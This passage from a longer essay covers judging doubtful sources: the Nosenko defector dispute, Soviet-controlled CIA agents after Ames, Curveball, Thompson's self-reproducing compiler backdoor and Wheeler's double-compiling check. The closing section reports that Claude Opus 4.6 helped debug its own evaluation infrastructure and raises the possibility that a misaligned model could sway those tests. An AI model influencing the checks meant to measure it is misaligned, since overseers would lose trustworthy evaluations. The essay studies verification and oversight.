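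Nosenko defected on 4 February 1964, less than eleven weeks after the assassination of President Kennedy. He said that he had handled the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had never recruited him. If Nosenko was a false defector, the Soviet Union might have sent him to hide its part in the murder. He also blamed routine KGB surveillance for the capture of Pyotr Popov, a CIA agent in Moscow, but supporters of the Monster Plot theory suspected a spy inside the CIA.

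The CIA locked Nosenko up on 4 April 1964. Hart later told a congressional committee that the confinement lasted 1,277 days, until October 1967, and that interrogators questioned Nosenko on only 292 of them. The CIA kept him first in an attic room and then in a windowless concrete cell built for him. He never confessed to being a false defector.

The officers on the case used a technique they called "mirror reading". Hart's CIA study found no definition of it in the thousands of pages they wrote, though it may originally have meant taking a defector's statement as evidence for its opposite. Doing so wrongly assumes that a doubtful source always lies. Even if the KGB had sent Nosenko, most of what he said would probably have been true, as most of Garbo's reports were.

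Nosenko could do little to help himself, as his leads on two Soviet diplomats show. He urged the CIA to recruit his old friends Vladimir Suslov, a senior United Nations official in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, who was posted in Paris. Both drank heavily and enjoyed life in the West, and the CIA had independent evidence that they might be open to recruitment. But in July 1964 the Soviet division wrote that other sources had also drawn its attention to Suslov, and it took this as support for its suspicion that the KGB was offering him as bait.

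That memo was based on a sensible idea. The KGB loses little by giving the CIA information it already has, so a lead that the CIA can confirm from its own files is weak evidence of a defector's honesty. But the division took the confirmation as evidence *against* Nosenko. An earlier memo, in March, contained the opposite complaint, that he had produced so little useful intelligence that this alone cast doubt on him. One critic inside the agency replied that this was wrong and that nobody had consulted the three people qualified to judge. Together, the two memos left Nosenko little he could say in his own favour.

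Nosenko's accusers presented their case in a paper of about a thousand pages in February 1967 and in a shorter version a year later. By then Helms had transferred Nosenko to the CIA's Office of Security, where Bruce Solie questioned him again under much better conditions. Solie concluded in October 1968 that Nosenko was genuine, and the CIA later employed him as a consultant. Hart reached the same conclusion in 1976. *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden 2011) also criticizes Angleton severely, but it draws almost entirely on earlier classified studies and papers by CIA officers, so its agreement with them adds less evidence than a new investigation would.

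### Bagley's case against Nosenko

Bagley never accepted these reviews. He argued in his book *Spy Wars* (2007) that the evidence against Nosenko was sound even without Golitsyn. Nosenko had lied about his rank, claiming to be a lieutenant colonel when he was a captain. He also said that a telegram had ordered him back to Moscow. This claim forced the CIA to accept his defection at once, but he later admitted that there had been no telegram. He claimed to have been deputy head of the KGB section that worked against the American embassy, but he seemed not to know things that the deputy head should have known.

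Bagley also thought that Nosenko's best information had done the KGB almost no harm. Nosenko had pointed to John Vassall, a British naval clerk spying for the Soviets, and to microphones in the American embassy in Moscow, but the KGB had to assume that Golitsyn had already revealed both. After the Cold War, some retired KGB officers told Bagley that the KGB had sent Nosenko. Other KGB officers and later defectors said that Nosenko was a real traitor whose loss had shaken the service.

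Bagley's supporters can cite the congressional committee that investigated Kennedy's assassination, which concluded in 1979 that Nosenko had lied about Oswald but did not establish why. The dispute continued after most of the people involved had died. The Wilson Center's *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (2014) lists Bagley and Royden on the same conference panel, and The Washington Times (2023) reported that interviews with Angleton and other counterintelligence officials had become public only the month before.

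Nosenko's lies are the strongest part of Bagley's case, because they are facts about him that he partly admitted. They show that he was an unreliable witness about his own career, but not that the KGB sent him, since a frightened man seeking asylum has his own reasons to exaggerate his rank and invent an emergency. Even if Bagley was right about Nosenko, it wouldn't follow that later defectors were false too, or that Golitsyn was right about the grand deception.

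### Heuer's five ways of judging a source

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, analysed the dispute in a 1987 essay, "Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment". He thought Nosenko was genuine, but he was more interested in why able officers who had studied the same man reached opposite conclusions. He was not a neutral observer, since in 1975, according to *Remembering Richards J. Heuer*, he feared that his position in the affair would stop him from advancing further in operations.

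The *motive* approach starts from what the enemy would gain by deception. The KGB could have sent Nosenko to discredit Golitsyn, to protect a spy in the CIA, or to clear itself of Kennedy's murder. But an imaginative analyst can nearly always find a motive. The first two motives also depended heavily on Golitsyn, because the KGB had most reason to discredit him if his theory was true, and he had made the idea of a spy in the CIA especially persuasive. An officer who used them against Nosenko was therefore relying on Golitsyn, perhaps without noticing.

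Bagley relied mainly on anomalies and inconsistencies, places where a source's story contradicts itself or what the analyst expects. To interpret them, he needed to know how often genuine defectors' stories have the same faults. Suppose that 80 per cent of false defectors and 60 per cent of genuine ones would lie about their careers. An analyst who starts out 50 per cent sure that a defector is false should be only 57 per cent sure after catching him in such a lie. Ten independent anomalies of the same strength would make the analyst about 95 per cent sure, which helps explain how a thousand pages of them could convince people.

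Nosenko's anomalies were probably far from independent, since a habit of boasting or a set of poor translations could produce many of them. Hart's CIA study found mistranslation, selective omission of data and deliberate misuse of the polygraph in the case. The CIA also had no written criteria for deciding whether a defector was genuine and had not systematically collected data on the psychology of Soviet agents, so it could not say how many anomalies were normal.

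In a *litmus test*, the analyst compares a new source with one whose reliability he considers settled. This is quick and often sensible, but the result is only as reliable as the reference source, which for Angleton was Golitsyn. Angleton could not discover a fault in the test from the defectors who failed it, however many there were. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer, would have made a better standard because he had supplied a great deal of valuable strategic information. But according to Hart's CIA study, Angleton was telling people outside the CIA that Penkovskiy was a Soviet provocation even when Penkovskiy was at his most productive.

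*Cost accounting* compares what the enemy lost through a source's information with what it could gain by deception. Garbo's warnings would have scored poorly because they came too late to do the Allies much harm. This method can avoid circular reasoning, since technicians can pull a microphone out of a wall whatever anyone thinks of Golitsyn. Bagley used it properly when he argued that Nosenko deserved no credit for secrets that the KGB already considered lost. The method fails when the supposed gain has no limit, because someone who believes that the KGB is protecting a spy at the top of the CIA can explain away almost any sacrifice.

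The best way to choose between the theories was a predictive test, in which an analyst works out what should happen if each theory is true, then waits. If there was a high-level spy in the CIA, investigators should eventually have found him, or later defectors with good access should have known of him. If Nosenko was a false defector, his leads should have harmed the CIA or led nowhere. Investigators found no such spy, and most later Soviet sources described Nosenko as genuine.

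But even this fails if the believer can dismiss each result, for example by calling the later defectors false too. The officers would have had to agree beforehand, in writing, on which results would count against Golitsyn, including some that did not depend on another defector's word. A test that takes ten years is also little use to an agency that has to decide next week whether to accept a volunteer, and it was even less use to Nosenko while he was imprisoned.

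### What the theory cost the CIA

Hart's CIA study points out that nearly all of the agency's sources of strategic intelligence inside the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1970 were volunteers. A theory that made every volunteer suspect therefore undermined the agency's main way of acquiring good agents. In October 1968 the CIA's own inspector general blamed the Soviet division's problems on its preoccupation with Nosenko and described its reputation for "excessive pessimism". Senior officers who had lived through the period told Hart that the Monster Plot had set CIA programmes back several years.

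Hart's evidence for the size of the damage is weaker than his language suggests. He didn't have time to search most of the relevant files and relied on a couple of cases. The people he interviewed disagreed. Murphy kept pushing for new operations despite his doubts about Nosenko, and the CIA made some attempts to exploit the leads to Suslov and Vakhrushev. Hart conceded that nobody knows how many more agents and defectors the CIA might have gained.

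The hunt for the spy inside the CIA also ended careers. Peter Karlow was innocent, but he came under suspicion because he seemed to fit Golitsyn's description, and he had to leave the agency. The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016) reports that the CIA apologised more than 25 years later and paid him close to $500,000. Edward Petty, one of Angleton's counterintelligence officers, eventually used the same kind of reasoning to argue that Angleton himself was probably the Soviet spy and that the KGB had sent Golitsyn to him. Few people believed Petty, but by the logic of the Monster Plot, Angleton could not refute him, because a spy at the top would also have protested his innocence.

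### The Sino-Soviet split

Golitsyn's theory also raised the estimate of the Soviet threat. He claimed that the Soviet Union and China had staged their quarrel to put the West off its guard, and Angleton agreed. If they were right, the United States faced a single communist bloc, and President Nixon walked into a trap with his opening to China in 1972.

Golitsyn's claim that the Sino-Soviet split was staged persuaded far fewer people than the case against Nosenko did. Moscow had pulled its technical advisers out of China in 1960, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another on their border. Diplomats, scholars and newspaper readers could see this evidence without relying on Angleton. Hart's CIA study notes that even some of Angleton's friends and supporters ridiculed the idea. Nixon went to Beijing anyway, so the theory had more effect on which Russians the CIA would trust than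 on American policy towards the two countries.

Angleton's reputation rested on his work on the KGB's secret political activities, where he controlled the data and no other expert could compete with him. The CIA forced him to retire at the end of 1974. When other officers could finally study his staff's files calmly, they repeatedly found no support for his central claims about the KGB's influence on world affairs.

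### A circle without a deceiver

Apart from Petty, most people who have studied the case think Golitsyn was sincere. He seems to have believed in the deception he described, and there is no good evidence that anyone in Moscow was directing him. Each new defector who contradicted him strengthened his supporters' belief, so he did not need the constant supervision that the British gave their double agents to keep the Germans deceived.

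The CIA needed to know how often Golitsyn was right on each subject, because he could be right about a spy in the British Admiralty and wrong about China. Testing his honesty would not have helped much. A perfect lie detector would have shown that he meant what he said, which might have made Angleton trust his theories even more.

A faction that worries only about a misaligned AI could miss the same danger in an honest one. Suppose an AI sincerely but wrongly concludes that the rival has planted false stories with the faction's human informers. It warns the faction, and analysts begin to discount any informer who contradicts it. Engineers could inspect the AI for hidden aims and correctly find none, but the faction would still be losing its independent checks. To keep them, it would have to continue reading the informers' reports while judging the AI's warning about each informer on evidence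 that came from neither of them.

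## Controlled Soviet agents and Curveball: reports passed on without the doubts

In the Golitsyn affair, the CIA rejected sources who were probably genuine. Twenty years later its Soviet division made the opposite mistake. It circulated reports from agents it knew or suspected were working for Moscow, often without disclosing its suspicions. In 2002 American intelligence agencies did something similar with an Iraqi informant's claim that Saddam Hussein had mobile germ-weapons factories. In both cases someone who handled the reports had good reason to distrust the source, but the officials who had to act on them mostly didn't know this, so they couldn't weigh the danger from the rival against the danger of being misled.

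### How Moscow came to supply the CIA's agents

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. In 1985 he betrayed ten American agents inside Soviet intelligence and elsewhere in the Soviet government, and at least nine of them died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995). He also told the KGB how the CIA communicated with its agents and how it checked that they were genuine.

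Moscow could then replace the agents the Americans had lost. It could force captured agents to keep reporting, or send new volunteers prepared for the CIA's checks. These agents delivered "feed" material, which is often true information that the other side has chosen to give away. *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (Deutch, 1995) lists this among the three main kinds of damage Ames did. John Deutch had become the CIA's director that May, after most of the damage was done.

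In 1987 one of the false agents, a KGB officer called Aleksandr Zhomov whom the CIA codenamed GTPROLOGUE, offered to sell the story of how the KGB had caught so many American agents. His documents attributed the KGB's success to good surveillance and luck, which drew attention away from Ames. He also promised to identify false volunteers whom the KGB was about to send, if the CIA treated them as genuine so that nobody in Moscow would suspect a leak. The volunteers arrived and took up much of the Moscow station's time. The CIA was relying on a controlled source to tell it why its other sources had failed and which new ones were false. Golitsyn had offered the same sort of guidance, apparently in good faith.

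### Ninety-five reports

CIA rules allowed officers to pass on a double agent's information if the report made its questionable origin clear. After Ames's arrest, a team of analysts and operations officers spent a year and a half assessing the damage. They identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 and found 95 that lacked a proper warning. Of these, 35 came from agents the CIA believed to be under Soviet or Russian control, and 60 from agents it had suspicions about. Other reports from doubtful agents did carry warnings, so 95 is not the total that Moscow supplied.

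The readers included defence officials and presidents, but public accounts disagree about how many reports reached the White House. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said in November 1995 that 11 had gone to presidents without proper disclosure (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports*, 1995). Most went to Ronald Reagan and George Bush, and at least one went to Bill Clinton shortly before he took office. A month later, Deutch put the number at three. He and Specter may have counted different kinds of document, since some of this intelligence went into summaries and some was delivered separately. *Bogus reports to White House heap new shame on CIA* (Cornwell, 1995) describes "blue border" reports so sensitive that couriers delivered them to the president by hand.

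The totals also depend on which agents the team thought Moscow had controlled. The team sorted the agents into three groups: those Ames admitted betraying who had kept reporting afterward, those he might have betrayed, and those whom neither he nor Moscow seemed to have identified. It treated the first group's reports as suspect and the third group's as credible, and argued most about the second group. Ames's admissions therefore helped decide which reports counted as tainted. He was serving a life sentence by then and had a reason to cooperate, but he was still a poor source for a complete list of the agents he had betrayed.

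### Why officers left the warnings off

The CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, investigated separately. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence summarized his findings in its report on the 1995–96 Congress, saying the agency appeared to have done little to verify what its Soviet sources told it, even after the executions. The agency had suspected tainted sources as early as 1986, and Hitz's office criticized the Soviet division's counterintelligence in March 1991, almost three years before Ames's spying ended. The directorate that ran the agents nevertheless "either failed to inform or misinformed" the people who read the agents' reports.

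Most of the omissions came from Robert Lubbehusen, the division's chief reports officer. Officials first thought he had sent out 16 unmarked reports from double agents, but Specter later raised the count to 27. Reports officers turned an agent's raw account into the document others read, and they wrote the line describing the source. Analysts elsewhere in the CIA had to accept that description, so a few people in one office could keep the rest of the government from learning of doubts about its information on the Soviet Union.

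Lubbehusen and some colleagues apparently thought the information was genuine and worried that a warning would distract readers from it. There is no sign that he meant to deceive anyone. They also believed they had screened out the disinformation, but they could do little more than judge whether each report was plausible, and the KGB knew from Ames what American analysts already believed. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's weapons planners were demanding raw Soviet military intelligence as fast as they could get it. Lubbehusen's successors kept omitting warnings, which suggests that the pressures of the office mattered more than one officer's judgment.

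Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, has argued that the division still needed sources and had to produce reports. By his account, double agents had fooled the CIA before. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports his conclusion that from 1961 to 1989 the CIA's intelligence on East Germany was only what the East German spy chief, Markus Wolf, wanted it to know. Robert Gates, one of Deutch's predecessors, also conceded that double agents had duped the agency in Cuba and East Germany.

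Hitz wanted to hold twelve people responsible, including Gates and two other former directors. The three replied that they could not have known the agents were under control, a defence Powers discusses in *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*. They may well have been right, but their inability to know was also the problem. Deutch took no action against the three former directors. By his account, he would have dismissed two of the twelve if they had still worked for the CIA, and he reprimanded the only one who still did.

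### Did the reports make the Soviet Union look stronger?

Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) says the CIA's damage assessment confirmed that tainted reports had led the agency and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian military capability, at least in some areas. Deutch told Congress that this "had a substantial role in shaping the debate". He thought the Soviets wanted to persuade Washington that Moscow was still a superpower with strong military research. The assessment singled out a late-1980s report on conventional forces, some analyses that changed plans for logistics and bases, and reporting that may have exaggerated work on cruise missiles and fighter aircraft.

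Ames would have distorted the estimate even if Moscow had fed the CIA nothing. The agents he betrayed might have reported how far Soviet military technology was declining, and after their arrest fewer people could do so. It is hard to tell whether an overestimate came from false reports or from the absence of true ones.

The claim about weapons purchases is much weaker. Specter first said that the disinformation had cost billions of dollars, then became more guarded, though he refused to concede that he had exaggerated. Larry Combest, his counterpart in the House, said there was no evidence that Moscow had passed any bogus information, and that the material was genuine and meant to establish the double agents' credentials. Deutch said the reports could have influenced programmes costing billions, but that their effect on the programmes the team examined ranged from negligible to "measurable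 but only on the margin". Specter cited a defence official's figure of about $200 million for purchases that the reports had speeded up.

Preliminary studies by the State and Defense Departments found that the reports had played no significant role in any decision on policy, doctrine or budgets, but both departments were judging their own decisions. The damage assessment also relied largely on the reports' readers for evidence of influence. A planning memo that the CIA (2017) declassified shows that the team planned to examine the agents' files first and then assess the reports' impact with the people who had used them. A reader who had never been warned about a report in 1989 might not remember in 1995 how much it had contributed to his views. Specter and his deputy chairman, Bob Kerrey, also complained that the CIA had not fully reviewed every report and that the State Department had taken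 no part in the CIA's survey of readers.

A Pentagon review found no weapons purchase that the tainted intelligence had shaped "in and of itself". That was always likely, because a fighter aircraft takes years to develop and many people have to approve it. But a report can influence a purchase without being decisive, by making one option seem a little more urgent to several committees in turn. Combest's point about genuine material is also inconclusive. The KGB could have passed on true reports about promising research projects and left out the ones that had failed. Every report would have survived a check, but the Americans would still have overestimated Soviet research. Deutch's conclusion that the effect was marginal seems the best supported, though nobody was in a position to measure it well.

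### Curveball's hundred reports

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile factories for biological weapons. The fullest official account of what followed comes from the WMD Commission (2005), which President Bush appointed to find out why American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq. Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, chaired the commission. Its public report refers to German intelligence only as a foreign service.

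The Germans questioned Curveball and refused to let American intelligence officers do so. They passed what he told them to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collects information from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports based on his account. It made no attempt to validate him, which the commission called a major failure. Its officials thought their service's role was to pass reports on and that validation was the analysts' job. They believed a source was validated if analysts found his information credible.

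The analysts found Curveball's reports credible because they were detailed and technically plausible, and because mobile factories fitted what the analysts already believed about Iraq's efforts to hide its weapons from inspectors. But a good liar with the right training can produce reports like that. Curveball really was an engineer and had worked at the site he described, so he could surround the invented part with accurate detail. The Americans treated plausible reports as proof that the source was reliable, then treated his reliability as a reason to believe the reports, much as Roxanne did with her fuel gauge. No single official had to make the whole mistake, because Defense HUMINT relied on the analysts to judge whether the reports were plausible, while the analysts relied on Defense HUMINT for the reliability of the source.

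Some independent evidence counted against Curveball. Satellite photographs showed a wall where he said trailers drove in and out of a building. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to deceive American satellites. That was possible, since Iraq did hide things, but it meant that they took a photograph contradicting Curveball as another sign of Iraqi concealment.

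In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for the president and Congress. They said with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making more. Earlier estimates had been much more tentative. The commission found that the biological judgments rested almost entirely on Curveball, and that the agencies did not adequately disclose this or the serious problems with him in the estimate.

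### Three more witnesses

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council about an eyewitness who had supervised one of the mobile plants. He said that three other sources supported the eyewitness's account, so his audience could reasonably think there were four witnesses.

One of the three was an Iraqi major who had defected with help from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. Defense HUMINT interviewed him in early 2002. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged that he was making things up, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so but didn't recall his original report. By July analysts were using the report again, and it ended up in the October estimate and Powell's speech.

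The right office had issued this warning in writing, but it failed because it was separate from the report it concerned. An analyst who searched for material on mobile laboratories could find the claim without finding the notice. Another supporting source had provided a single report on transportable facilities, which he contradicted in October 2003, after the invasion.

### How far the warnings about Curveball got

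The early warnings concerned Curveball's behaviour more than his honesty. In May 2000 an American officer saw him for a medical assessment, the only known meeting between him and American intelligence before the war. The officer thought Curveball had a hangover and was surprised to hear him speak English, because the Germans had said that he didn't. In early 2001 the CIA heard that the Germans were having trouble controlling him. In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that some of his conduct was typical of fabricators, although the service was still inclined to believe much of what he said. An analyst could reasonably have read these warnings as a description of an unstable man with a true story. The commission thought the analysts should still have been more sceptical, and that they had become too attached to a source who supported their assumptions.

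That autumn, the head of the CIA division that dealt with German intelligence asked a German representative in Washington for a meeting with Curveball. The representative advised against it, saying that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would still stand by the reporting in public to avoid embarrassment. The division's officers took their doubts to senior CIA officials. In December they argued about Curveball with the analysts, and the analysts won. The analysts knew far more about biological weapons, but the dispute was about whether Curveball was telling the truth.

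A last written warning came on 27 January 2003, when a CIA station told headquarters that the Germans had been unable to verify Curveball's information and urged serious thought before anyone used it on such an important subject. The division chief said he also raised the problem by telephone with the CIA's director, George Tenet, on the night before Powell's speech. Tenet denied receiving any such warning. The commission heard both accounts, so it is not established that Tenet knew about the doubts. Officials just below him certainly did, but Powell did not.

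Three days after the speech, United Nations inspectors went to the site and found that it did not match Curveball's description. The invasion went ahead the following month. When American troops found two suspicious trailers in northern Iraq that spring, the CIA and the DIA compared them with Curveball's account and announced that they were biological weapons plants. Later investigators concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. The trailers were the agencies' first physical evidence, but they weren't an independent check on Curveball's account because analysts used that account to interpret them.

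The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. By then investigators in Iraq had found that he lost his job in 1995, when he claimed to have started work on the mobile plants. In 2011 he publicly admitted that he had made up the plants.

The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though critics of the war have often blamed the White House for the errors. The commission had no mandate to examine how officials had used the intelligence, so it could not say whether a clear warning about Curveball would have affected the decision to invade.

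### One source, or several that nobody can check

The October estimate depended on one man, but his evidence looked abundant because it was spread across almost 100 reports. This is the easier kind of dependence to discover, because somebody can go through the footnotes and count people instead of documents. The agencies could then have told Powell that the claim depended on one asylum seeker whom no American intelligence officer had questioned. The remedy was also fairly clear, even if the Germans made it difficult. The CIA needed to talk to Curveball, visit his workplace or find somebody who had worked with him.

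Counting how many sources agreed would have made matters worse in the Soviet division, because the KGB could make the division's several agents tell matching stories, as the Twenty Committee had done in Britain. Interviewing all the agents would not have helped much, since Ames had told the KGB how the CIA tested them. Useful evidence had to come from sources the KGB did not control, such as satellite photographs of factories or the accounts of people who had left the country on their own initiative.

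The doubts also disappeared in different ways. The Soviet division's officers had a rule requiring a warning and decided, report by report, not to follow it. Nobody made a comparable decision about Curveball. Defense HUMINT never formed a judgment of him that it could have attached to his reports, and the existing warnings were in cables, meetings and one man's account of a lunch. Punishing the people who broke the rule makes sense in the Soviet case, but punishment would do little in Curveball's, because most of those involved believed that somebody else had checked.

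### Is a suspect source better than none?

Someone could fairly argue that a doubtful source was still worth having, and that a rule against using one would leave a government without information on the subjects its enemies hide most. The CIA had lost nearly all its real agents in Moscow, and Iraq had been without weapons inspectors since the end of 1998. Some of what the controlled agents supplied was also true.

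This test of the reply uses the numbers from the worked example. The faction again starts with a threat estimate of 0.20. An honest source is right 90 per cent of the time, and a controlled one always reports a grave threat. Suppose the source is now equally likely to be honest or controlled. An estimate's error is the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the threat is real and 0 if it isn't. The last column gives the average error over everything the source might report.

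| What the faction receives | Threat estimate after an alarm | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | (stays at 0.20) | 0.16 |
| Reports with an accurate warning about the source | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| The same reports without the warning | 0.69 | 0.24 |

So the reply is right about the source but wrong about what the agencies did with it. The suspect source is slightly better than none if its reports carry a warning, and a good deal worse if they don't. On these figures, reports without a warning do more harm than good once the chance that the source is controlled exceeds about 26 per cent.

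In the example, readers would lose little even if a warning made them ignore the report completely, as was feared. Their average error would be 0.16 instead of 0.14, whereas they risk 0.24 by taking an unmarked report at face value. The loss would be larger if an honest source were much better informed than anyone else, and the officers evidently believed they had such sources. But they could have told readers how likely it was that an agent was under control without identifying him.

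Without Curveball, the agencies would still have had their earlier, more tentative judgments about what Iraq might be capable of. These would have been wrong in the same direction, but Powell would have had no eyewitness.

### What the reforms changed

Deutch responded to the Ames findings by replacing the CIA's top three levels of management. He also set up a process under the National Intelligence Council to tell readers of sensitive reports more about the sources. Analysts and counterintelligence officers were to help validate agents from the start of each case, and officers were to be promoted more for the quality of their recruits than for the number. These measures addressed the real causes fairly well, but they applied mainly to the CIA's own agents, and Curveball's reports reached Washington five years later through the Germans and the Pentagon.

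The WMD Commission made 74 recommendations. Its chapter on *Analysis* proposed "mission managers" who would take charge of a subject across all the agencies and encourage competing analyses. It also recommended that finished reports show their sources more clearly. In 2007 the new Director of National Intelligence issued standards requiring analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The heads of the collecting agencies also had to submit formal assessments of the sources behind the main judgments of each national estimate. If this rule had existed in 2002, Defense HUMINT would have had to state in writing that it had never validated Curveball.

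Secrecy limits what such rules can achieve. *CIA HUMINT Compartmentation*, part of the Senate's 2004 inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, describes sensitive-source reports that only people on a short list could see. The agencies told the Senate's investigators that they couldn't be sure they had found all of these reports. Analysts can't describe the weaknesses of a source whose file they aren't allowed to open, and the most secret sources are often the most influential.

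Little public evidence shows whether the reforms made estimates more accurate, because the estimates and the source reviews are mostly secret. The longer history is not very encouraging. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, compares American efforts to detect foreign deception since the Second World War to a rollercoaster. The CIA built up a capacity to detect deception in the mid-1980s, as Ames began selling the identities of its agents, but that capacity then declined so steeply that officials had to re-establish it in 1994 and 1995.

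Another warning failed to get through at the CIA in 2009. The agency had high hopes that Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, would lead it to the deputy head of al-Qaeda. A Jordanian intelligence officer told a CIA officer in Amman that Balawi might be drawing the Americans into a trap. The CIA officer suspected that the Jordanian was jealous of the colleague who handled Balawi, and did not pass the warning on. About a month later, Balawi blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan and killed seven Americans who had come to meet him.

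## Checking a suspect tool with itself or with a second tool

An intelligence service that doubts an agent can look for a photograph or another witness, but people who doubt a computer program usually have to check it with other programs, and sometimes with itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler he had built that could pass such a check while doing harm.

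Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler turns it into an executable, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but very few people can follow. The compiler is also a program, so it must itself be compiled. The C compiler is written in C, so each new version is usually compiled with the previous one.

Thompson first showed that a compiler can retain information its source code no longer contains. He wanted the compiler to accept \v as the symbol for a vertical tab. The existing compiler didn't support the symbol, so he wrote the character's number, 11, into the source code, compiled it and installed the result. Then he replaced the 11 with \v. The installed compiler already translated \v as 11, so it could compile source code that defined \v as \v. Every later version would also translate \v as 11, although the number no longer appeared in the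 source code.

Thompson hid an attack in the same way. He added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password that he knew. The other recognised the compiler itself and inserted both pieces into it. He compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both pieces from the source code.

Someone who suspects the compiler can read every line of its source code and find nothing wrong. If she rebuilds it from that source code using the installed compiler, the compiler will put both pieces back, and the new executable will match the old one. As with Roxanne's ten fuel readings, she would see the same match whether or not the tool was broken.

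The attack worked in practice. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts that people who had the corrupted compiler noticed it growing by one byte each time they recompiled it. They experimented until its self-copying broke, and Thompson was never sure they realised what they had found. The extra byte was his mistake, so a more careful attacker would not have left that clue. Attackers have since corrupted programmers' tools in simpler ways. The security company FireEye estimated that a doctored copy of Apple's Xcode put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps in 2015.

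Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Wheeler thinks this standard is too strict, since nobody can avoid trusting other people's work. He thinks the real problem was the lack of a practical, independent way to check that an executable matched its source code.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler supplied one in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), which expands a few sentences that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Suppose an investigator suspects compiler A. She has what its makers claim is A's source code, and the source code of its parent P, the compiler that supposedly produced A. She also finds another compiler, T, which has a different origin and can compile P's source code. She then takes these steps:

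1. She repeats A's claimed history by compiling A's source code with P, and checks that she gets A. If she doesn't, she is probably missing some setting or library, and should find it before going on. A corrupted compiler can pass this step.
2. She compiles P's source code with T. The result is stage 1.
3. She runs stage 1 to compile A's source code. The result is stage 2.
4. She compares stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

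Writing c(s, x) for the result of compiling source code s with compiler x, the last step tests whether

A = c(source of A, c(source of P, T))

Stage 1 and P will almost certainly be different files, because T and the compiler that built P choose different machine instructions. But they should behave alike, because they come from the same source code. Two good C compilers, given a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, will produce different executables that both print 4. Stage 1 and P are compilers, so they should produce identical output when they compile A's source code. If A contains Thompson's hidden code and T doesn't add it, stage 2 will lack that code and the comparison will fail.

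Wheeler proved that, given the procedure's assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to the source code. A mismatch shows only that some assumption was false, which could mean an attack or a badly recorded setting. A match doesn't show that the compiler is harmless, because the source code itself might contain something malicious, but the investigator can now look for it by reading the source code, which programmers do every day.

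T has to be trustworthy only for these two compilations. It could contain a back door of its own, so long as nothing in it affects them. To defeat the test, an attacker would also have to corrupt T so that it reproduced A's corruption bit for bit. The investigator can choose T after the attack, keep her choice secret, or write T herself. T can also be slow and primitive, because it has only one compiler to compile. She does need to trust the computer she runs the test on and the program that compares the files.

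One objection to checking a compiler with a second one is that different programmers often make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in the 1980s with programs that separate developers had written to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too. Wheeler accepts the finding but argues that it hardly affects his test. Thompson's attack takes clever, deliberate programming, so a second compiler is extremely unlikely to contain the same attack by accident. Knight and Leveson also simulated a million inputs, whereas Wheeler's test concerns only one pair of source codes. He concedes that the test would miss an ordinary bug that both compilers shared.

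Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used compiler. Others later applied it to GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for rebuilding an operating system. They recompiled Mes on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC and got the same file every time. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, since the checking systems shared so much software.

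### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

AI developers now have a similar problem. In February 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to the card, staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic concedes that this could let a misaligned model influence the systems meant to measure it, and that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

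Anthropic believes the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it considers its training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in this model. Only the second reason rests, at least partly, on tests of Opus 4.6, so it is weaker wherever those tests ran on code that the model had debugged. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for acknowledging the circularity without resolving it, which seems fair.

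*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* makes the stronger charge that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outsiders had only days to test the model. Anthropic describes more human involvement. It says a separate internal team criticised the findings, outside experts took part in some of the testing, and the chief executive and another senior official made the final decision.

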